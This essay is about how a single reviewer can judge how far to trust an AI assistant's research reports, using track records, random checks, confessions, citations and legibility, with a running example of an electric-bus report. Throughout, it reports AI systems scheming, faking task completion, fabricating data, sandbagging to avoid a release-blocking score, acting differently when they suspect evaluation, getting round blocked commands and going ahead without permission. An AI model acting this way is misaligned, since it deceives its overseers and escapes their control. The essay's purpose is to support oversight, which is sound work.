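In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims, and can also look into the professors who wrote it and the peer review it went through. Most judgements mix the two. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because this suspect probably couldn't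 invent such a story. The same details would be much weaker evidence if the suspect could.

A track record is evidence about the process that produces the work, so it matters most when the output is hard to judge. A reviewer often has other evidence about a human colleague, such as good reason to think the colleague is trying to do good work. Carlsmith notes that this kind of evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so reviewers have to judge the work itself more strictly.

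How strictly they can judge it depends on the work. Carlsmith describes three broad kinds:

- In "number go up" work, people ask whether a measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In normal science, people have to interpret results, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting them.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, because no answer arrives in time to settle the matter.

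The bus report contains claims of each kind. A meter can measure how much electricity a bus uses. Deciding whether a trial in Spain applies to Norway takes judgement, but leasing a bus for one winter would test it. How people will want to travel in twelve years is open to debate. A good record on meter readings is weak evidence that the forecast is right.

Carlsmith writes about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He thinks there is a real chance of handing it to AI safely. Much of it is normal science, which people have judged fairly well, and its experiments run at the speed of computers. The AI assistants only have to match the best human experts, whose work is easier to judge than superhuman work. Companies in many other industries also need reliable ways to evaluate AI work and will pay to develop them.

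He also thinks researchers can test whether good behaviour carries over to work they can't check. Suppose they can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2, which gives them some evidence about level 3. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of such experiments, and the results would help people decide how far to trust AI with conceptual work.

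His doubts are mostly about that conceptual work. Experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so it isn't clear whose approval should count. If the case for a dangerous system's safety is wrong, there may be no chance to correct it, whereas a mistake in ordinary AI development may just waste a training run. The experiment with difficulty levels also fails if the model is deliberately manipulating the results.

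### Does the new work resemble the old?

Two claims can look alike but differ greatly in difficulty. The models that Sánchez tested were far less reliable when an answer took five look-ups than when it took two. A person who had mostly checked prices copied from brochures would have little evidence about whether the twelve-year saving was right.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast within single projects. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credit, processors for experiments and full web access. Researchers who had spent months on the same questions for the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

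The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The human reviewers were impressed by the agents' reading of earlier work and thought the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents then tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious hypotheses within hours, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human reviewers. The agents needed to redesign the research, but they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

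Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict how the agents would do. Of the eleven who answered the relevant questions, nine expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and seven expected them to cherry-pick results. The agents got past nearly every technical obstacle, and the researchers found no sign that they had misrepresented results in the final papers. The collaborators put the chance of a favourable review at only 30 per cent, so they were better at predicting that the agents would fail than how they would fail. If AI researchers can't predict which parts of a project an agent will do well, an office manager's sense that a new task is "much like the last one" is a weak reason to drop checks.

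The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the research team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the failures, but newer models may do better.

Agents did worse in a larger test. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, in directions proposed by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they reported work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, helper agents also invented or misreported results five times, but the main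 agent, which had instructions to double-check them, caught every case. Together, the studies show that a record of honest reporting in one setup is poor evidence about another. They don't show that the instruction to double-check made the difference, because they used different tasks.

Evaluating the process can also take longer than evaluating the output. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by members of the same team, reports that they spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs from a handful of runs.

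### Would the assistant behave the same way?

A contractor may work carefully only while the client is watching. The most serious version of this in AI is scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own aim and behaves well in tests to avoid discovery. A clean record is little evidence against scheming, because a capable schemer would produce one too. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming, and the rest of this argument doesn't assume that they were.

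Difficulty alone can change how a model behaves. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of its attempts. An assistant with a perfect record on questions that have answers might therefore behave quite differently on a question that has no known answer, such as the winter range of a bus that nobody has driven in winter.

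Training can have a similar effect without any intention to deceive. Training a model on approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. It could also make the model careful about citations, which reviewers look up, but careless about assumptions, which they seldom question.

Ryan Greenblatt addresses the hardest version of the problem in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). He uses "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and deciding on strategy. People couldn't check much of that work even if they had the time. He mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem and asks what else deference would require.

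The systems would have to pursue people's aims faithfully on vague and enormous tasks, well beyond anything their developers could have checked in training. They would need good judgement on questions where they would get little or no feedback. They would also have to keep both qualities through the equivalent of years or decades of human work, while accepting correction and shutdown. Greenblatt suggests that they should match the best human experts rather than be perfect, in the hope that systems at that level would make their successors more trustworthy. He guesses that if the first systems were good enough, they would probably manage the risks, but he thinks that deferring in a hurry would be extremely dangerous.

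Employers often judge people by giving them trial work, and Greenblatt thinks this works reasonably well when nobody is trying to game it. But employers know much more about how people vary than about how AI systems do, and a developer can change a model's habits more than habits ever differ between people. He would therefore add other tests, such as whether a model can reproduce research that its training data didn't include. Developers could also vary how well they supervise a model in training and measure how much its behaviour changes. If slightly worse supervision makes the model much worse, its good results probably won't extend to work that nobody can supervise.

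Greenblatt also suggests selecting training methods with a test that takes few resources, then applying one that takes more to see how far the results fall. The half-hour recheck of claims that had passed is a small version of this. He expects such tests to help developers improve their systems, but not to give strong assurance. He says that for some projects that would take people years, checking the result could also take months or years.

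Once people had deferred to AI systems, part of the systems' job would be to keep assessing how well the arrangement was working and to bring people back if necessary. That may be unavoidable if people can no longer follow the work. The person with twenty reports can still follow what the assistant writes, so they shouldn't let it decide when its own record is no longer good enough.

### Errors that gather where nobody looks

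Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches whether the next one is safe. This research leads to an overall estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

Their argument starts with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Safety research has many such tasks. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. If people judge this badly, a model that learns from their feedback will judge it badly too, and the same people will approve its mistakes.

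Human researchers also make mistakes that their colleagues miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this to be worse with AI:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice, so the remaining ones gather where reviewers are least likely to catch them.
- An agent's errors may not resemble a person's. It might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. A reviewer may not think to look for something a human researcher would hardly ever do.
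- Agents share the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), training methods and data, so their errors are likely to coincide.
- They can produce far more research, which makes connections between studies harder to trace and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
- Some future arguments may be beyond any human reader.

Shared errors can make a set of individually reasonable papers misleading. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is safe but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each paper has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if the shared theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and all ten papers would be wrong if it were, the chance is at least one in ten.

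For numerical estimates, statisticians have a formula for how much agreement is worth. If the errors in any two of n equally reliable estimates have a correlation of ρ, then averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten reports that estimate the winter range, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, count as 10/8.2, or about 1.2 reports. A thousand would count as 1.25. The difficulty in practice is that nobody knows ρ, and it can change suddenly when an assumption that many reports share turns out to be false.

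In most fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues don't think safety research can count on this, because people might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

### Replies to the objection

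Much AI-written work isn't like that. The objection is weaker where errors show up quickly and do little harm, so it applies less to a trial timetable than to the purchase of sixty buses. A record is also worth more for the timetable, because it includes passengers' complaints as well as the reviewer's verdicts.

Another reply is that machines are getting much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on research papers that evaluate government policies. Eighteen months earlier, the best checkers had found around 30 per cent of the errors. By February 2026 they found about five in six, and in July one reached 99 per cent on the part of the test with single errors. If checkers can find nearly every error, it matters less which parts human reviewers don't check.

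But the 99 per cent applies to errors that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott catalogued, which people already know how to describe. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about errors that people don't recognise. The checkers could remove most ordinary mistakes from the bus report and still share the assistant's unexamined assumption about how people will travel.

Researchers can partly test for unrecognised errors by studying people who know less than experts. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether AI help lets those people catch them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests on problems that only experts can judge. If a method reliably helps non-experts, it may also help experts with work that is beyond them, but that conclusion would still be an extrapolation, like the one from level 2 physics problems to level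 3.

Two larger remedies are still incomplete. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests learns nothing about honesty that the tests don't measure. Developers could also split hard questions into parts that people can judge, but some parts will still be hard to judge, and nobody has a good method for combining answers whose errors are correlated.

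One of their suggestions would also reduce the amount of reading. An agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies that keep as much of the information as possible. A second agent would see only those studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and its accuracy would show how good the summary was. People could then review a few studies carefully instead of skimming hundreds. But this review would not check the original research itself, so a mistake that runs through all of it could survive in the summary.

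The objection is an argument about what is likely to happen, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often AI-written research hides such errors. It suggests that another 500 checks of the same kind would add little, because they would miss the same errors, but it doesn't show that the person's first 500 clean checks are worthless.

### How doctors and auditors earn lighter supervision

Many medical schools and hospitals now use an approach that the medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed in 2005, in which trainees earn the right to work alone one activity at a time. A trainee first watches a procedure, then performs it with a supervisor in the room, then with a supervisor on call, and finally alone. A trainee who may stitch wounds alone still needs separate permission to perform surgery alone. Supervisors also consider whether the trainee recognises their own limits and asks for help.

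Auditors face a similar question about a company's internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. Under the international standard ISA 330, an auditor who tested a control last year can sometimes rely on that result, but must first find out whether the control has changed. After a relevant change, the auditor must test it again. Otherwise, the auditor must test it at least once every three audits, or every year if it guards against a risk the auditor considers significant. Even when controls are good, the auditor must do some direct work on every material type of transaction.

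Several of these features suit an AI assistant well. A good record at copying figures can justify lighter checking of that task but not of forecasts. The record can expire after a change or a fixed period, and some direct checking can continue however good the record is. US laboratories already check the work of people who screen cell samples in much the same way.

A trainee who can stitch a wound on Friday is the same person on Monday, but a developer may have replaced an AI assistant over the weekend, so its record may no longer apply. Suppose a new model arrives every thirteen weeks and a reviewer makes 100 random checks a week. Even if every check is clean, it takes three weeks to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and twelve weeks to show that it is below 0.25 per cent. A reviewer who insisted on the stricter standard would have one week of lighter checking before starting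 again with the next model.

The old model's record may still be a reasonable first guide to the new one. The two models Kirgis and colleagues tested shared most of their weaknesses. But the Opus agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up the same allowance in just over two days and had little left for writing the paper. A supervisor who had learned to push the Opus agents to do more would have made things worse by doing the same with GPT-5.6 Sol.

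An assistant's mistakes can also spread more widely than a trainee doctor's, because the same bad habit can appear on the same day in every office that uses the model. But a model is easier to re-examine. The organisation can give a new model the questions behind the 500 confirmed claims and compare its answers with the confirmed ones that afternoon, while a hospital could not have a new doctor repeat five weeks of a predecessor's work so quickly. The comparison covers only old kinds of question, and it is useless if the model's training data included the answers.

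### When to restore the checks

A person who checks less should decide beforehand what would make them check more. Otherwise they will have to decide when they are busy and it is easiest to keep checking less.

| What happens | Why the record no longer covers the work | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model arrives, or someone changes its tools or standing instructions | The record describes a different system | Rerun the old questions and return to the original number of random checks |
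| The assistant gets a new kind of task | Skill at the old task may not transfer | Treat the assistant as untested at that task |
| The stakes rise | An error is as likely as before but does more harm | Check every load-bearing claim |
| A reviewer finds an error that nobody can explain | The same cause may have affected other claims | Check similar claims until someone finds the cause |

Higher stakes can outweigh even an excellent record. Suppose the person first guessed that 5 per cent of claims were wrong, and the 500 checks lowered that estimate to at most 0.6 per cent. The decision then grows from leasing three buses to buying sixty, so an error in the winter range could cost twenty times as much. By the rule for ranking claims, checking the winter range is now worth up to 0.6 × 20 / 5 = 2.4 times as much as it was when the assistant had no record.

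The cause of an error matters more than the number of errors. If one of the 500 claims had been wrong, the upper limit on the error rate would have risen only from 0.6 to about 0.95 per cent. A reviewer who traces the error to a misprint in the source can correct it and move on, but if nobody can explain why the assistant wrote 20 per cent when the trial's table showed 35, every figure it has taken from a table is in doubt. Checking thirty of those figures and finding no errors would put their error rate below about 10 per cent, which may be enough for a routine report but not for the buses.

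None of this works if random checks stop, because a developer can change a model without telling its users, and the first sign may be an error that someone happens to find. Suppose the assistant's error rate jumps to 5 per cent overnight. A person who makes twenty random checks a day and recognises every error they examine has a 95 per cent chance of finding one within three working days, after sixty reports have arrived. With five checks a day, reaching the same chance takes twelve working days, or 240 reports. The person can choose how many checks to make by considering how many reports they could manage to recall.

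## What must the assistant do for one person's review to be enough?

For one person's review to be enough, the assistant must do part of the reviewer's job. A reviewer can reward good work only if they know, or can find out, what the author knows about its faults. Paul Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem, and one of his examples is plagiarism. A program that copies a story has the source available, but even a judge much cleverer than the program might have to search every book ever written to find it.

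In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an overseer B gives an agent A a reward B(y) for a piece of work y whose true quality is U(y). If A can't predict where B(y) will differ from U(y), it gets the most reward by doing the best work it can. If A knows something about y that B doesn't, it can predict B's mistake and exploit it for a higher reward.

Suppose the assistant can't find a winter range for the buses. A report that admits this deserves 6 points out of 10 and gets 6. A report with an invented figure deserves 2, but a reviewer who believes the figure gives it 8. If the reviewer catches a share q of inventions and gives those reports 0, inventing earns 8(1 − q) on average, which is less than 6 only if q is more than a quarter. The person who checks 36 random claims out of 800 looks up any given claim only 4.5 per cent of the time. Scoring those reports −50 instead of 0 would lower the break-even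 to about 3.4 per cent, which that person could exceed. But the penalty would also apply to honest mistakes, which often look the same as inventions.

An assistant can sometimes settle an overseer's doubt by showing more of its work. Suppose it solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only a few squares. The overseer may have found a different solution and can't tell whether those squares fit a valid one, but the assistant can prove that they do by handing over the whole grid. It can't rule out every fault this way. Decoding a hidden message proves that a picture contains one, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. Similarly, an assistant can show the page that gives the winter range, but it can't show that the report leaves out nothing important.

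The reviewer therefore needs the assistant to volunteer what is missing. A developer could try to encourage this by rewarding informative explanations as well as good work. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers the case where a good explanation lowers the score for the work itself. The two rewards then conflict when the reviewer most needs the explanation.

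### Reporting what it guessed, skipped or failed to do

Every report should list what the assistant didn't do, what it guessed, and what it tried without success. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train this habit without the reward for honesty conflicting with the reward for the answer. After answering, a version of the company's GPT-5 Thinking model writes a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

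*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a model that tricks the scorer in its work may still be honest in its confession. Suppose the model has a 10 per cent chance of writing a program that honestly passes its tests and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the scorer. Training then favours the trick. In the confession, a lie might again succeed half the time, but admitting the trick and pointing to it is easier and will probably convince the scorer more often, so honesty earns more reward.

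OpenAI tested this with a scorer that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the scorer became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The confessions became more accurate even though the same weak scorer graded them, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

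Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of all responses. If half of the responses broke instructions, the model would have failed to confess to nearly 9 per cent of the violations. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake. A confession might therefore expose a winter range that the assistant made up, but probably not one that it misread from a table.

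The method has other gaps. On a test of deliberate underperformance, Barak and colleagues found that a newer round of training seemed to make confessions worse. The model mostly admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a score that would have stopped its release. They also warn that a model may confess honestly when asked but not volunteer anything people didn't think to ask about. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. The paper proposes training the honest reporting into a separate add-on that is switched off while the model works. OpenAI describes its experiment as a small proof of concept.

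Models in ordinary use still claim to have finished work that they haven't. The 29 per cent that Bowkis and colleagues cite for GPT-5.5 on impossible coding tasks came from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 7 per cent, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. Rates like these may not be comparable between versions. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception for this task after an earlier round of tests.

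The newest figures are better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as Astra and, when the search tool was unavailable, failed to mention this about ten times as often. Both tests were meant to provoke dishonesty, so they don't show how often it happens in normal use. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a weak baseline, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

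OpenAI also used each model to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring program flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence or claiming too much success, in 13.6 per cent of Astra's runs and 19.5 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In an example from Jarmak, one model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44 per cent of the tasks. Jarmak would treat an agent's "done" only as notice that the work is ready for checking.

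A person can test this requirement by setting tasks that can't be completed, such as quoting from page 60 of a forty-page document or giving the result of a trial that never took place, and seeing whether the assistant says so. These tests are quick because the person already knows the right answer. If the assistant answers ten such tests honestly, without hiding a failure in any of them, the person can be 95 per cent confident that it hides this kind of failure less than about 26 per cent of the time. A reviewer can also check any failure the assistant admits. Checking is harder when it reports no failure, and the reviewer has to either trust it or estimate how often it hides something.

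### Evidence that takes a minute to check

For each claim that matters, the assistant should supply the exact passage that supports it, the page number, and a calculation the reviewer can rerun. This mainly saves time looking for evidence. Cutting each check from three minutes to one would let the reviewer fully check 6.8 reports a day instead of 2.7.

Easier checks also seem to make people accept fewer wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, but in hard ones they led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, because following a marked path took much less effort than solving the maze. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them more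 money. They seem to have weighed the effort of checking against what they would gain from it.

Unlike a maze, a report usually doesn't contain all the evidence needed to check it. The experiment by Irons and colleagues is closer to a reviewer's job, and in it only passages from the source saved time without letting more wrong answers through. An assistant should therefore attach the source's own words. Its own explanation of why the claim is right would give the reviewer something else to check.

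Quoted passages need checking too. In Ahuja's tests, about 90 per cent of the passages that models cited appeared in the source when the models were simply given the task. The share rose to 93 per cent when their instructions required citations and 95 per cent after a second pass. A program can search for a quotation in seconds, but Ahuja found that converting the files to another format caused a fifth of the apparent failures, so someone should look at the page before calling a quotation invented. Even a genuine quotation may not support the claim, and judging that takes a person or a second AI system.

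To test an assistant, the reviewer can pick ten citations at random and time how long it takes to find each passage. They can also change one input to a calculation and see whether the answer changes. If lowering the winter loss from 35 to 20 per cent doesn't change the number of buses needed, the calculation shown isn't the one that produced the answer. The reviewer can check all of this from outside, but they can't tell whether the assistant also found evidence against the claim and left it out.

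### Writing to be checked

A persuasive report and a checkable one may contain the same facts, but the checkable one states each step separately so that a reader can find any step that is wrong. Training an assistant on human approval tends to favour persuasion, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train for the opposite in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used school mathematics problems and three kinds of model:

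- A small "verifier" learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A larger "helpful prover" earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky prover" earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

After each round, the verifier trains on the new solutions, including the tricks that fooled it before. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that a weak verifier can follow, even as that verifier becomes harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The same process therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

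The helpful prover was also less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss known as the legibility tax. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how much checking the work will get. Suppose one assistant makes 40 errors in a day's reports and the reviewer catches 30 per cent of them, which leaves 28. A more checkable assistant makes 60 errors, but the reviewer catches 70 per cent, which leaves 18. The second assistant is better for this reviewer, but it would be worse if nobody checked the reports, because it would leave 60 errors instead of 40.

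Later work has tried to avoid the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has one model solve the problem as accurately as it can and trains a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solution has to match the original, but it may not. Bastounis and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra silently repaired a false proof while translating it into Lean. The experiments with school mathematics also had clear right answers to train on, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for a report that recommends electric buses, which has no such answer.

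A reviewer can use the idea of the sneaky prover to test the assistant's writing. A colleague asks the assistant for ten short passages, changes an important fact in five of them, and has the assistant rewrite those five to fit the change. If the reviewer can't pick out the false ones with the sources at hand and two minutes for each passage, the assistant's style makes errors too hard to find. This measures the writing directly, so nobody has to rely on the assistant's claim that its writing is clear.

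### The same work without an audience

If an assistant works harder when it expects a check, its record will look better than its ordinary work. The reviewer can't see whether the assistant expects a check, but developers look for signs of this in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

OpenAI reports that in Apollo Research's tests, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at the high setting. In one of the tests, Astra falsified data in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only a few days for testing, and it thinks that, given so much awareness of evaluation, such low rates are not substantial evidence about how well Astra is aligned.

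OpenAI's replay of staff tasks gives some reason for optimism. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6 per cent of these runs, but it still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks where neither model mentioned it. However, a model may suspect a test without writing it down. According to the same system card, Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and includes less that would incriminate it. In one evaluation, telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write less. A critical review, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, considers several of OpenAI's conclusions unjustified, including the assumption that all of Astra's better behaviour is good news.

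One person can run a simple version of this test. They give the assistant twenty similar tasks, telling it in ten that an expert will check every claim and in the other ten that the text is a rough draft nobody will review. A colleague shuffles the results, and the person checks 100 random claims from each group without knowing which group each claim came from. If 5 are wrong in one group and 15 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. At three minutes a claim, the checking takes ten hours, or nearly two days of the person's review time.

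Finding a gap would be good evidence that the assistant fails the requirement, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it passes, because the assistant may not have believed what the person told it. This requirement depends more on trust than the others do, though choosing what to check only after the work is finished reduces that dependence.

### Less to read, and questions asked early

A report doesn't meet the reviewer's needs if nobody has time to check it, even if every sentence is true. The person with twenty reports has eighteen minutes for each. Five checks of three minutes each leave three minutes for reading, enough for about 700 words. If better evidence cuts each check to one minute, thirteen minutes remain, enough to read all 3,000 words. The assistant can write longer reports if it makes their claims quicker to check. It can also put supporting detail in an appendix that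 the reviewer opens only when checking a claim.

An assistant could also meet a word limit by not mentioning the depot's electricity connection. The limit has to apply only to the main text, and the list of gaps and guesses should be the last thing cut.

Some decisions belong to the person, such as whether cheaper transport matters more to the town than cleaner air. The assistant should raise these before it writes the report. Clear instructions about when to ask seem to help. OpenAI tested its models on ambiguous tasks in simulated offices, with and without a written policy on when to stop for the user's approval. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for Astra.

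The assistant also has to wait for the person to answer. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some of those cases, its reasoning shows that it knew the messages were automated.

To test this, the reviewer can leave an important choice out of a request and see when the assistant mentions it. The reviewer can check the other requirements with a word count and a clock. The reviewer can't see every choice the assistant makes without asking, such as comparing only electric buses, but reading the plan first will reveal some of them.

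### Corrections that reach every affected page

Suppose the reviewer corrects the winter loss from 20 to 35 per cent, so the buses can no longer cover the longest route. The town may then need more buses, or chargers along the route, which would change the twelve-year saving and perhaps the recommendation. If another of the day's reports uses the saving in a budget, that budget is now wrong too.

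To update everything a correction affects, the assistant needs a record of which claims depend on which. A spreadsheet keeps this record automatically in its formulas, which update when their inputs change. In prose, the assistant can state each figure once, refer back to it elsewhere, and list the conclusions that use it. After a correction, it should report every passage it changed, and the reviewer's earlier approval of those passages should no longer count. Similarly, Jarmak recommends giving corrected code a new identity so that nobody mistakes a verdict on the old version for one on the new version.

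There is little direct evidence on this, but OpenAI has tested whether models apply a refusal to similar cases. In its coding tool, a second model can block a command and tell the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, while Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the working environment, such as a denied login, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Apollo also found that Astra, after falsifying data, sometimes repeated the false claims in reply to follow-up questions or withheld the correction.

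A reviewer can test whether the assistant carries a correction through by correcting one figure and seeing what else changes. The reviewer first lists everything that should change, then uses ordinary software to compare the old and new versions. Searching for "20 per cent" will find copies of the old figure, but the reviewer needs the list to check whether statements that depend on the figure changed too. The comparison also shows whether the assistant altered anything it should have left alone. Reviewers can check any file they can see this way, but for other people's files they have to trust the assistant's list of what the correction affected.

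### Does this only move the trust elsewhere?

One objection is that, under several of the requirements, the assistant helps the reviewer decide whether to trust it. If it is dishonest about its work, it may also be dishonest about its failures.

The objection would hold if the reviewer trusted a report more because the assistant admitted no faults in it. Such a report should get the same random checks as any other. But an admission gives the reviewer something specific to check. If the assistant says it guessed the winter range, the reviewer can check that figure first, without deciding whether the assistant is honest in general.

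Random checks can also measure how much the assistant leaves out. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 errors this way over several weeks, and the assistant had already flagged 12 of those claims as guesses or failures. That suggests it discloses about 60 per cent of its errors, though with only 20 errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. The estimate doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty, because the reviewer chose the claims and looked up the evidence. The checks also guard against an assistant that admits trivial faults to draw attention away from a serious one.

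Part of the objection survives, because the estimate covers only errors that the reviewer can recognise, and no test fully shows how the assistant behaves when it expects no review. The reviewer still trusts the assistant on both points. For the rest, the chain of trust ends with someone who has looked at the evidence, as Hardwig's account requires.

### One passage, written twice

The bus report might usually contain a paragraph like this:

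> Electric buses work well in cold climates. In independent trials, winter reduced their range by only about 20 per cent, which leaves ample range for every route in the network. If the buses charge overnight at the existing depot, the town can convert its fleet without disrupting services.

Written for a reviewer, it might look like this:

> The buses can't cover route 7 in winter. They travel 300 km on a full charge (maker's data sheet, page 2), but the trial found "a mean loss of range of 35 per cent in January" (trial report, page 41). That leaves 300 × (1 − 0.35) = 195 km, and route 7 needs 220 km a day (timetable, page 3). The plan would work at any loss below about 27 per cent. I assumed the town's winters are no colder than those in the trial. I couldn't find whether the depot's electricity connection can charge sixty buses overnight, but the network operator can confirm this. I need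 a decision before I write the rest of the report. Should I compare models of electric bus, or look at other ways to run route 7?

The times below are illustrative. They allow a minute for each source when the page number is given, and longer when the reviewer has to find the source.

| Step | Usual version | Version for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the passage | under 1 minute | under 1 minute |
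| Find the trial and its winter figure | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| Find the range on a full charge | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Find the longest route | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Work out whether the buses can cover it | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Look for evidence about the depot | 10 minutes | none, as the gap is stated |
| Total | about 31 minutes | about 5 minutes |

The second version is more than twice as long and much less reassuring. An assistant could still invent the quotation on page 41, but the reviewer would find out within a minute. Checking the first version would take longer than the eighteen minutes the reviewer has for the whole report, so they would probably approve it anyway.
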